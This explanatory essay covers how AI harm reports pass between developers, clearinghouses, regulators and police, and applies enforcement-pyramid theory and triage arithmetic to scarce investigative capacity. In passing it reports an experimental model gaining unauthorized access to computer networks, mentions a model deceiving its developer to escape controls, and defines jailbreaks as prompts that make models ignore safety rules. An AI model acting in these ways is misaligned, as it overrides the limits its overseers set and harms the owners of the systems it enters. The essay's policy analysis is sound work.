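# Tiered escalation of AI harm reports under scarce enforcement capacity

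## What AI harm reports are and who can act on them

An AI harm report is a notice to a body able to act that an AI system, or a person using one, has caused harm or may cause it. The receiver can be the company that developed the system, the platform on which people use it, a clearinghouse (an organisation that gathers reports from many senders and forwards them), a regulator or the police. These receivers form tiers, starting with the developer or platform, then the clearinghouse, the regulator and the police. Report escalation means passing a report to a higher tier. A higher tier is roughly one with stronger powers over the person or firm in question, though it may not supervise the tiers below it; police do not supervise regulators, for example. Most of these bodies receive more reports than their staff can investigate, so it matters which reports are escalated.

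In a Florida case, a report went directly from an AI company to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Bonita Springs who allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Monitoring software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. The woman now faces a felony charge.

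The same chat could have been handled in other ways. Anthropic might have closed the account and told nobody, as The Next Web (2026) reports OpenAI did with the user who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. If the woman had lived abroad, the report would have passed through more agencies. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, and the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. If she had uploaded child-abuse images, the report would have gone to a national clearinghouse. If Claude had encouraged her, a relative could have complained to the state's attorney general, making Anthropic the suspect.

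### Four kinds of report

The Florida report began inside the company, but others begin elsewhere. Where a report begins largely determines who holds the evidence and who is accused.

Users and victims complain about what an AI system did to them, or what somebody did to them with one. They mostly complain to the business they dealt with directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported product problems, in which 81% went to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. The poll covered consumer products in general, but chatbot users are probably not much more likely to contact a government agency. Complaints also catch problems that automated monitoring misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,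 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure counts faults in running services rather than injuries, so it is only a rough guide to how many harms monitoring misses.

Misuse that a company detects among its own users is different because often no victim knows there is anything to complain about. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, the company banned a cluster of Russian ChatGPT accounts that were promoting a fake Israel-based think tank. Readers of the campaign's posts could hardly have reported it. The accused in such a case is the user, so the company has little reason to hide what it found, though cost and privacy may discourage it from looking very hard.

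The incentives reverse when the failure lies in the company's own system, because the company with the best logs then also has the most to lose by sharing them. The Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to OpenAI in August about an experimental model that had gained unauthorized access to several computer networks. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company apologised in September for access that had taken place in June. Lawmakers have responded by requiring companies to report "serious incidents", events grave enough that the law makes reporting compulsory, though the definition varies. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act counts only harm that has happened, whereas California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk.

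Finally, outside researchers report flaws, typically jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. These flaws can be reported before they harm anyone. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that a jailbreak for one language model often works on many others, so telling only one developer warns only a fraction of those who need to know. They therefore want a mechanism that routes such findings to every affected party. They also cite earlier work finding that companies' terms of service discourage this research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it.

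Wei and Heim classify dangers by how far they have progressed. An issue is a fault in the system, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and a harm event is one that did. Researchers mostly report issues, and victims mostly report harm events.

### What each tier can see and do

Developers and platforms see the most, because they can read the prompts, replies and account histories on the services they run. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag an account, trained reviewers read the material in context, and a limited subset of cases gets a deeper investigation. The company can refuse a request, change the model, ban the user or make a referral, which is a report that a company or clearinghouse sends to the authority responsible for acting on it. OpenAI's referral threshold, the level of evidence and danger at which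 it sends a case to police, is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company cannot see beyond its own service. It cannot find out whether the user owns a gun or enter a house, and a banned user can move to a competitor's chatbot the same day.

A clearinghouse can combine partial information from several senders. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which gives people a single contact point for many sorts of incident and then sends reports of ecological damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of railroad accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. A clearinghouse can also merge duplicate reports and find the right receiver. It generally cannot fine or arrest anyone, so its usefulness depends on how the next tier responds. Public incident databases look similar but do less. OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected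 Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that gathers news reports of AI incidents. It records the farmer's arrest after the fact and does not refer the case to anyone.

Regulators have power over firms and, depending on the statute, can demand documents, order changes, impose fines or restrict sales. They see little of what happens day to day, and learn of most events from firms' mandatory reports or from complaints. Reviewing those reports properly is expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. They also argue that existing agencies can often deal with AI harms under their current powers. This avoids creating a new regulator, but someone must then decide which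 agency should handle each report.

Police can search, seize and arrest, and no other tier can physically stop a person. But they start with only what the sender chose to include. Rijo reports that the suspect's lawyer in the Brazilian case, who denies his client's guilt, argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's queries and not ChatGPT's replies. If so, they had to judge intent from only his side of the conversation. A report is actionable if it gives the receiver enough information to take a next step, and higher tiers need more. An account name and a threat are enough for a ban, while police need a real person, a place and evidence that will hold up in court. Police also have no say in how a company trains its models, so arresting a user does not change the chatbot.

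### When developer and platform are different companies

The bottom tier names both developers and service providers because these are sometimes separate firms. OpenAI both develops its models and runs ChatGPT, so a complaint about ChatGPT reaches people who can ban the user and people who can alter the model. Wei and Heim observe that most developers are currently also service providers, but they expect more intermediaries that build products on models from several developers.

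Suppose a tutoring app runs on another company's model. A child's parents know the app's name, so they complain to the app maker, which holds the account and can close it but cannot retrain the model. The model's developer can retrain it but may see only a stream of requests from one business customer. Unless someone passes the complaint to the developer, the underlying fault remains for every other app that uses the model. Developers do leave some of the work to the businesses that use their models. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) offer outside developers moderation tools for supporting their own users.

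An open-weight model may have no operator. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download them and run the model on a private machine. The developer then has no account to ban and no log to read. Bommasani and colleagues say that open-model developers may be ill-equipped to track the impact of their models directly, and suggest looking instead to the sites that host models, which can count downloads or queries. A hosting site can also take complaints. If the copy runs on somebody's own computer, a victim's remaining options are the police and the platform where the fake image or the threat appeared. The developer can still use a report to fix the next version, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

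### Escalating a report and escalating a sanction

"Escalation" can refer to two processes. Report escalation means passing a report to a different body. Sanction escalation means that the same regulator imposes harsher penalties as a firm continues not to comply, such as a warning, then a fine, then the loss of its licence. The standard model of sanction escalation is the enforcement pyramid, which ranks measures from persuasion at the base to loss of licence at the top.

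Companies also use tiered escalation on a smaller scale against their users. ChatGPT may warn people who seek child sexual abuse material, suspend them temporarily and remove the accounts of repeat violators, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*. These steps alone do not send a report to anyone. The Florida case went straight to the police and did not have to go through warnings first.

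Confusing the escalation of reports with the escalation of sanctions leads to bad rules. "Start gently" is often sensible advice about sanctions, because many firms will fix a problem when asked. Applied to reports, it would mean that a report of a planned shooting had to go through a complaints desk first. A skip rule avoids this by sending a class of reports straight to a higher tier, but it doesn't determine how harshly that tier should respond.

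### Choices in designing a reporting system

Anyone setting up a channel for harm reports has to settle several questions in advance. Wei and Heim drew up seven from the literature and nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. The right-hand column applies them to AI harm reports.

| Dimension | Options | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability | Whether reporters expect help or punishment |
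| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Which harms come to light, and at which tier |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Which agency has the expertise |
| Level of risk materialization | Hazards, situations, near misses, harm events | How many reports arrive |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary; mandatory | Whether firms can stay silent |
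| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Who dares to report, and whether anyone can follow up |
| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | How much staff time each report costs |

Whether a reporting system is meant to learn from mistakes or to penalize them constrains the rest of its design. A firm will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that fines it for them, and Wei and Heim find that systems with both goals are rare in practice. US aviation solved this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The design alone does not guarantee reports, however. When the railroads copied it, only 23 of some 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard their data, would participate more like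 airlines than like railroads.

Of the choices in the table, the level of risk is the one most likely to overwhelm a body short of staff. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. At that ratio, an agency that receives reports of ten harm events a week could receive up to 3,000 more reports a week if it also collected near misses. Those reports are valuable for learning, but only if someone reads them. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it after reviewing the reports received.

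### Queues and backlogs

A tier's enforcement capacity is the number of reports or cases it can properly handle in a given period. For example, a police unit that receives 200 cases a week and can handle 50 falls behind by 150 every week. After ten weeks the backlog is 1,500 cases, and if the unit works in order of arrival, a new case waits 30 weeks before anyone opens it. After a year the backlog is 7,800 cases, which would take three years to clear even if no new cases arrived. With twice the staff, the unit would still fall behind by 100 cases a week.

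Capacity must also exceed the average number of incoming reports, because reports arrive in bursts and some take far longer than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue with random arrivals and random handling times, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(capacity − arrivals). With a capacity of 50 reports a week and 45 arrivals, that is a fifth of a week. With 49 arrivals it is a full week, and with 50 the queue has no stable length. A tier that must answer urgent threats quickly therefore needs some idle time, though this is hard to justify in a budget.

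OpenAI, the FBI and a ministry all forwarded the Brazilian farmer's case, but he left custody after 54 days because the investigation had run late, according to Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI'ı harekete geçirdi*. An investigation can run late for reasons other than a lack of investigators, but the effect is the same.

An overloaded tier has to triage reports, deciding which to act on first, later or not at all. How well triage works depends on precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. Suppose 20 of the unit's 200 weekly cases are real, a precision of 10%. Picking 50 at random would find five real cases on average. Now suppose companies practise defensive over-reporting, sending another 200 doubtful cases because they fear blame for missing a killer. If two of those are real, the unit has 22 real cases among 400, and a random 50 would include fewer than three on average.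 The extra reports therefore reduce the number of real cases found, unless the unit can tell which cases are likely to be real before spending time on them.

A firm's risk of being sanctioned for breaking the rules depends partly on how many other firms break them. If a regulator can pursue 50 firms a year and 200 are in violation, each has a one-in-four risk of being pursued. If 500 are in violation, the risk drops to one in ten, even though the regulator's capacity hasn't changed. Enforcement swamping occurs when violations outgrow a fixed enforcement capacity in this way, so that each violator's risk of a sanction falls.

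## The enforcement pyramid and when escalation works

A regulator that can pursue only 50 of 500 violating firms can choose which 50 and announce in advance how it will choose. Suppose it warns all 500 and promises to pursue only those that ignore the warning. If 450 then fix the problem, the regulator can pursue all of the other 50.

The enforcement pyramid is a more general version of this idea. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) in response to a long argument between regulators, who mostly believed in persuading firms, and academics, who mostly believed in punishing them. They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and choose its next step based on how the firm responds.

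### The game between firm and regulator

The theory builds on a model that Scholz, in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, published in 1984. A factory emits sulphur. The firm can comply with the aim of the rules or evade them, and the regulator can be flexible or enforce every rule to the letter. Ayres and Braithwaite reprint these payoffs, which show the tons of sulphur removed each year and the annual cost to the firm:

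| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The $4 million is the cost to a firm that develops a clever way to cut pollution and then has to install the legally required scrubber anyway. If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading whatever the regulator does, and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict whatever the firm does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so they end up at 75 tons and $3 million, which is worse for both than 100 tons and $2 million.

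Repeated meetings can change the outcome. Under a tit-for-tat strategy, the regulator starts out flexible, turns strict after the firm evades, and becomes flexible again after it complies. A firm that evades once saves $1 million now. To regain flexible treatment, it must comply in the next round while the regulator is still strict, which costs it $2 million more than usual. Evading pays only if the firm values a dollar in the next round at less than 50 cents today. The same threshold applies to a firm that plans to evade forever.

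A firm has less reason to care about the next round if it doubts there will be one. With these payoffs, a firm should evade if it thinks the chance of dealing with the regulator again is below 50%. Persuasion therefore also requires some enforcement capacity, because someone has to come back and check.

In this game, the regulator must also forgive. If it stayed strict forever after one lapse, complying would cost the firm $4 million a year and evading would cost it $3 million, so it would never reform.

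### From persuasion to loss of licence

Ayres and Braithwaite extended the regulator's two options into a series of steps. In their example, the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator goes up a step when the current one fails and comes back down once the firm complies.

One reason for starting at the base is that punishment takes time. Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will spend more time in court than in mines. The other reason is that firms have mixed motives. Braithwaite had interviewed managers of nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, and found that they often obeyed expensive rules because they thought it right, even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Treating such people as criminals tends to make them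 resentful, and they stop telling inspectors about problems. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War, that 20% of firms will obey any rule, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will probably obey as long as the threat to the 5% is credible. These percentages are one administrator's impression, but if they are even roughly right, a regulator that always punishes first wastes most of its effort.

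The middle steps matter because firms don't believe threats that are out of proportion. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a station off the air will hardly ever use it, and the stations know this. Middle steps also make stalling costly. A firm can save money by dragging out talks if the penalty stays the same however long it negotiates.

Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that persuasion will sometimes fail. A profit-seeking firm that expects to meet the regulator only once, such as a foreign customs offender, will cheat. Some managers would rather close than take orders, so fines don't move them and the regulator has to remove their licence. In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, Braithwaite (2005) adds the case of incompetence. If a nuclear plant's manager lacks the engineering knowledge to run the plant safely, no penalty will supply that knowledge. He still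 presumes that regulators should start with dialogue, even for serious breaches of nuclear safety, unless there are compelling reasons not to. The legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black have proposed wider exceptions.

### Why a severe threat can save work

Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the more severe the top sanction, the less often the regulator will need it, because firms will settle earlier. Firms that settle also carry out some of the punishment themselves. They may compensate victims or pay an outside lawyer to investigate them and publish the results. This costs the regulator much less than a trial.

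However, the saving depends on what firms expect of each other. If 450 of the 500 violators heed the warning, a firm that ignores it is certain to be pursued, but if all 500 ignore it, each faces only a one in ten risk and ignoring it is probably sensible. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. A severe sanction that the regulator has visibly used helps to persuade firms that others will comply, while enforcement swamping can lead them to expect the opposite.

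Ayres and Braithwaite had thin evidence for this prediction. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, one group had enormous powers and almost never used them. It included the central bank, which could take over other banks, and the broadcasting tribunal, which could revoke licences. But the data could not show whether these agencies got better results than others, since a regulator may have no prosecutions either because firms fear it or because they have captured it.

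Some regulators bluff about the penalties a firm faces. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss Keith Hawkins's study of British water-pollution inspectors, who hinted that going to court would have terrible consequences, though the actual fines were trivial. The bluff worked, but a single firm willing to litigate could have exposed it. AI developers with large legal departments would be well placed to expose a similar bluff.

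The conditions that favour persuasion also make capture more likely. The Australian agencies were more cooperative when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, and when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms. A regulator of frontier AI developers would fit this description. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to let a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, join the negotiations with the firm, and sue if the regulator doesn't act.

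### Harrington's model: inspecting past violators more

The economist Winston Harrington published a model in 1988 in which the regulator escalates its scrutiny as well as its sanctions. He wanted to explain why most US plants seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though inspections were infrequent and fines rare. The regulator sorts firms by their records, treating a first violation leniently and inspecting known violators more often.

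A numerical example shows why this helps a regulator with a small budget. Suppose complying costs a firm $10,000 a month, the law caps the fine at $15,000, and the regulator can inspect one firm in six each month. If it inspects at random, the expected fine for violating is $2,500, so no firm complies.

Now suppose it keeps a good list and a bad list. Each month it inspects 10% of the firms on the good list and moves any violators to the bad list without fining them. It also inspects 50% of the firms on the bad list, fines violators the full $15,000, and moves any it finds complying back to the good list. A firm on the bad list that thought only about this month would still violate, since the expected fine is $7,500. But a firm that never complies stays on the bad list and pays an average of $7,500 every month. If it complies when it is on the bad list and violates when it is on the good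 one, it spends about two months on the bad list for every ten on the good list, and its average cost is only $1,667 a month. So firms comply a sixth of the time, with the same number of inspections that previously produced no compliance.

The regulator can get more compliance by making the bad list harder to leave. If only one clean inspection in ten gets a firm off the bad list, the firm spends 20 months there for every 10 on the good list. It complies two-thirds of the time, at an average cost of $6,667 a month, which is still less than $7,500. This requires inspecting about 37% of firms a month, because more of them are on the bad list. Inspecting firms at random at that rate would still produce no compliance, because the expected fine would be $5,500.

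No firm pays a fine in either version with two lists, so a regulator can issue few fines and still pose an effective threat. However, firms on the good list violate the rules freely until someone catches them. That may be acceptable when a firm emits slightly too much sulphur, but it is a poor policy when a first violation could kill somebody.

### What escalation is worth in US air pollution

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the value of escalation under the US Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labels plants with repeated or especially serious violations as "high priority violators", and inspects and fines them more. They give the example of a Texas oil refinery where a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals in 2011. The EPA gave the refinery the label, and when the refinery had another minor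 release in 2012, its fine was double what it would otherwise have been. It lost the label in 2013, after two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

Their data cover about 108,000 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. A 2019 draft by Blundell and colleagues gives these quarterly averages:

| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
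| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| Average fine, counting plants that paid none | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a major pollution-control investment | not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

This looks much like Harrington's two lists with a third one added. But the table alone can't show that escalation works, since the plants with the worst records may also have the worst equipment. So Blundell and colleagues built a model in which each plant decides every quarter whether to invest, weighing the cost against the fines, inspections and loss of reputation it expects if it doesn't. They inferred how costly each of these was from the plants' actual choices, then simulated what the same plants would do under other rules.

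In the simulation without escalation, regular and high priority violators pay the same fine for similarly grave violations in the same industry and region. Blundell and colleagues estimate that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed at their current level, and that total fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage constant. The simulation also removes the direct cost of the high priority label but leaves inspection rules unchanged, so the estimates cover escalating penalties and not the extra inspections that are central to Harrington's model.

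In the 2019 draft, which put the two figures at 167% and 533%, the results depend heavily on differences between plants. When the model assumes that all plants have the same costs, ending escalation raises damage by only about 21%. When costs can vary, some plants find it cheaper to remain violators unless penalties keep rising, so ending escalation raises the share of high priority violators from 1.3% to 30.1%. The version with varying costs is probably more accurate because it fits the plants' actual investments better. Its estimates are still imprecise, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 30.1% has a standard error of almost 12 percentage points, and the estimated increase in fines is even less certain.

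In the same draft's simulation, doubling the fines for high-priority violators reduced pollution damage by less than 3%. Having some escalation seems to matter much more than making it steeper.

### A two-period example

In an online appendix, Blundell and colleagues use a simplified case to explain why escalation needs fewer fines. A plant has one violation in period 1. It can invest at a cost of θ, and the investment clears the violation before period 2 with probability q. Without investment, the violation remains. A new violation occurs in period 2 with probability p. Inspections are free and reveal everything, but imposing fines burdens the regulator, so it wants the plant to invest while collecting as little in fines as possible.

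The appendix gives the general argument. Below are the results for the three policies it compares, with θ = $80,000, q = 80% and p = 25%.

Under a linear policy, the plant pays a fixed fine for each outstanding violation in each period. Investing lowers the expected number of violations in period 2 by q, so the fine must be at least θ/q, or $100,000, to make the investment worthwhile. The plant pays this in period 1, before it can fix anything. In period 2 it has 0.45 violations on average (0.2 from failed repairs and 0.25 new ones) and pays another $45,000, bringing total expected fines to $145,000.

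Under static escalation, the regulator fines only plants with two outstanding violations. The chance of this is 25% for a plant that doesn't invest and 5% for one that does. The fine must now be θ/(pq), or $400,000, to make up for the small difference between these chances. But only 5% of investing plants pay it, so the expected fine for an investing plant falls to $20,000.

Under dynamic escalation, the regulator fines a plant in period 2 only if the plant had a violation in period 1 and did not invest. A fine just above $80,000 is enough to make every plant invest, so no plant pays it, even if its repair fails through bad luck.

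Dynamic escalation thus works with a much smaller maximum fine than static escalation, which helps where the law caps penalties. But it requires the regulator to know whether the firm really tried to fix the problem. An inspector can see a new filter on a smokestack, but would find it harder to tell whether an AI developer has retrained a model properly or merely blocked the exact prompt in the complaint.

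### Tests with weaker results

Even if escalation can work, regulators may not use it as the theory intends. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked Australian firms how a regulator had treated them during an investigation and how they had responded. They found little evidence of tit-for-tat. Where it did happen, they found slight evidence that it improved firms' behaviour and none that it improved their attitudes. Enforcement that fit a "restorative justice" interpretation of the theory had clearer effects on attitudes, but none on behaviour.

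This finding could mean that the theory fails or that hardly anyone has tried it. Even on the second reading, a new AI regulator with few staff would have to carry out a strategy that established agencies apparently struggle with. The study measured firms' perceptions, which is the right measure because a firm can't respond to an escalation it doesn't notice. In related work on Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that businesses managed compliance better and had better attitudes towards it when they saw the agency as both strong and fair, but again only a minority saw the agency as responsive. Braithwaite is more optimistic about the evidence, citing a 2016 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime.

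Tit-for-tat also works badly when either side makes mistakes. *When Immediate Responses Fail* (2018), an article in the Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law, argues that when each side is unsure what the other has done, a single error can start an endless series of retaliations. If a regulator wrongly punishes a compliant firm and both sides then copy each other's last move, the firm evades in the next round while the regulator is flexible. In the round after that, the firm complies while the regulator punishes, and the two keep alternating. Under Scholz's payoffs, the firm then pays an average of $2.5 million a year instead of $2 million, and the regulator removes an average of 87.5 tons instead of 100. Both would have done better if one of them had let the first mistake pass.

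Many harm reports are wrong or unverifiable. If only 10% of the reports about a company are real, a regulator that escalates after each one will do so without cause nine times out of ten. It should escalate only in response to reports it has confirmed, and confirming them takes staff.

Gezelius (2019) raises a different objection in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* (Law & Policy). He argues that tit-for-tat is most likely to succeed where the law matches public morality, because persuasion at the base of the pyramid relies on people accepting that the rule is right. They need to support what the law demands and respect the authority of those who made it, and legal guilt has to match what they regard as blameworthy. He bases this hypothesis on earlier studies and doesn't test it himself, but it seems plausible. Most developers would agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a child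 to commit suicide. They are less likely to agree on when a near miss is worth reporting, so persuasion may work less well for near-miss reporting rules. Gezelius adds that inspectors need more competence to align law and morality, which somewhat reduces the resources saved by relying on persuasion at the base.

### Braithwaite's answer for states with little capacity

The theory requires a severe sanction at the top, and severe sanctions are expensive. In a 2005 paper, Braithwaite considers what a government should do if it can't afford them. He argues, in part, that weak states need the pyramid more than strong ones do. An overloaded agency that pretends to enforce every rule spreads its staff thinly, and serious offenders learn how much they can get away with. Concentrating on firms that have refused to reform at least gives some of them a reason to worry.

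His other proposal is to escalate by enlisting more partners. At the base, the state relies on the firm or industry to regulate itself. If this fails, the state brings in other organisations with influence over the firm, such as a campaign group or a professional body. If the firm still resists, the state adds more, perhaps including a foreign regulator or an international agency. Braithwaite notes that a campaign group can also start the process itself. A human rights group might first publicise an abuse alone, then involve Human Rights Watch and the US embassy, and later add UN agencies, the EU's embassy and an investigative journalist.

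Braithwaite also suggests paying insiders to do some of the enforcement. In a qui tam action, a whistleblower sues a company that has broken the law and keeps a share of the penalty, which Braithwaite puts at 25%. The US revived this old English practice in 1986 for fraud against the federal government, and had recovered more than $12 billion by the time he wrote. Whistleblowers could be even more useful in AI companies, where much of the evidence is in internal logs and test results that outsiders can't get.

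Braithwaite acknowledges the weak points of this approach. Campaign groups in poor countries have little money, and only a few organisations in any network have enough connections to organise an escalation. Big business also has its own networks, which are often stronger. Wealthy states can need this approach too. The 15 US attorneys general who wrote jointly to OpenAI in August 2026 were pooling their powers against a company that could probably outspend any one of their offices.

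### From sanctions to reports

A regulator can apply some of this directly to harm reports by sending ordinary complaints to the developer first, setting a deadline, and taking over the ones that remain unresolved. As with the 500 violators, this saves effort only if developers believe that the regulator will take over. Harrington's model suggests keeping a record, so that complaints about a company that has ignored earlier ones go to the regulator sooner. A company that has shown it fixed its problems could then go back to handling complaints itself.

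Enlisting partners is even closer to report escalation, since both bring in organisations with powers that the first one lacks. But Braithwaite's partners join the original body, which stays involved. Handing a report over to another organisation achieves nothing if nobody there has time to read it.

But under the pyramid, a regulator responds to how a firm behaves over months or years, whereas a harm report may concern a victim or an event that can't wait. Suppose a developer can resolve 80% of a certain type of complaint in one hour each, while the regulator would need 20 hours for each. Trying the developer first saves the two of them an average of 15 hours per complaint, or 75 hours for each complaint that the developer fails to resolve and the regulator receives late. This is worthwhile as long as the delay does less harm, per delayed complaint, than those 75 hours of staff time could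 prevent. That is easily true of wrong advice about a refund, but not of a planned shooting.

The person planning the shooting isn't in a repeated game either. He may not know that anyone has reported him, in which case he can't respond to a warning by behaving better, and if he acts there may be no next round in which to punish him. Ayres and Braithwaite's case for starting gently depends on the target being able to respond to a warning and on the regulator being able to punish him later if he doesn't. Their argument applies much better to the company whose chatbot he used, which will deal with the same regulator for years.

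Harm reports also differ from the pyramid in who controls escalation. In the pyramid, one regulator decides when to escalate and uses mostly its own resources to do it, so it has a reason to hold back. Whoever escalates a harm report leaves the work to the receiver. A company can forward a doubtful case to the police in minutes and leave them with days of work, which encourages defensive over-reporting. It can also decide not to forward a case that deserved police time.

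That choice is most dangerous when the lowest tier caused the harm. If a company's own model has broken into somebody's network, a rule of starting at the base means the company investigates itself and decides whether the regulator should hear about it. In Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme a firm may also begin by regulating itself, but the regulator is watching and can step in. A reporting system has a similar check only if victims, employees and researchers can report directly to the higher tier, and somebody there has time to read what they send.

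## How a tier chooses which reports to act on

A tier that can't investigate every report should spend its hours where they prevent the most harm. A simple way to do this is to give each report a score:

score = (chance the report is true × size of the harm × share of the harm that acting would avert) ÷ hours needed

Staff then work down from the highest score and stop when the hours run out. Here are three invented cases, with harm in arbitrary units:

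| Case | Chance true | Harm | Share averted | Hours | Average harm averted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gave one user bad health advice | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A user may be planning an attack | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| An account is impersonating somebody | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

The impersonation ranks highest, although the attack would do 500 times as much harm. If the numbers are right, this order is correct, because in 20 hours staff could deal with 40 impersonation reports and avert about 65 units of harm, compared with 25 for investigating the attack. But if enough impersonation reports arrive to take up all of the staff's time every day, they will never investigate a possible attack.

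Many systems therefore reserve some capacity for grave harms, for example with a team that handles only threats to life. One justification is that the harm scores are moral judgements, and few people would accept that 500 impersonations are as bad as an attack. Another is that starting a small case can leave too little time for a large one. Suppose the tier has 20 hours and only the three cases above. If it investigates the impersonation first, it no longer has the 20 hours that the attack needs, so it investigates the health advice instead. The two investigations avert 2.62 units of harm, whereas investigating the attack would have averted 25.

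The score also leaves out the harm caused by delay. Suppose the attack, if real, will happen this week, but delaying the closure of the impersonation account by a week would lose only a tenth of its benefit. Closing the account now rather than next week averts 0.16 units, or 0.32 per hour, while the attack still scores 1.25. A tier that expects to reach the impersonation next week should therefore investigate the attack today.

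A quick first check can also change the order. Suppose one hour of checking lets staff dismiss 90% of false attack reports, but they also wrongly dismiss 20% of real ones. They then spend the remaining 19 hours each on only 13.5% of the reports. On average, a report takes about 3.6 hours and averts 20 units of harm, which gives a score of 5.6 and puts possible attacks at the top of the list.

### Why most flags are false

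Quick checks matter most when the harm is rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence, and an automated detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. Because harmless users outnumber planners by about a million to one, the detector flags 90 planners and about 10,000 harmless users. Under 1% of the users it flags are planning violence.

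Catching more planners would hardly improve precision. Even if a detector caught all 100, about 99% of its flags would still be false. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.001% would help more, but precision would still be only about 8%.

Now suppose people review every flag, keeping 80% of the real cases and removing 99% of the false ones. That leaves 72 planners and 100 harmless users, a precision of about 42%. If each police investigation takes 20 hours, the police need about 3,400 hours instead of 200,000. At ten minutes per flag, the review takes about 1,700 hours. However, the reviewers dismiss 18 real planners, on top of the ten that the detector missed.

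These results depend heavily on how good the reviewers are. If they remove 95% of the false flags instead of 99%, 500 harmless users remain and precision falls to about 13%. That could easily happen, because reviewers read the same text that the detector misclassified, and a violent short story can look like a real plan. OpenAI similarly has trained staff check what its automated systems flag, so its process probably has the same weakness.

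Sidhu and colleagues expect that, as monitoring grows, companies will find it harder to catch incidents without overburdening the people who check alerts. They also point out that the AI industry has no standard way to classify incidents. If ten companies each send a regulator their "severe" cases, the regulator can't assume they all belong at the top of its list, so it has to spend some of its own time ranking them again.

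### What inspectors gain by choosing well

Some of the best measurements of how much these choices matter come from inspectorates, which are also short of staff but choose which sites to inspect rather than which reports to act on.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether more inspections would make factories cleaner. According to J-PAL's summary of the same title, 481 of 960 highly polluting plants received extra inspections and the other 479 served as a comparison group. Each plant in the treatment group was meant to have one inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year.

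The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections went to plants at random, and inspectors found fewer extreme violators there than at the plants the regulator chose. When the regulator could choose, it visited half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

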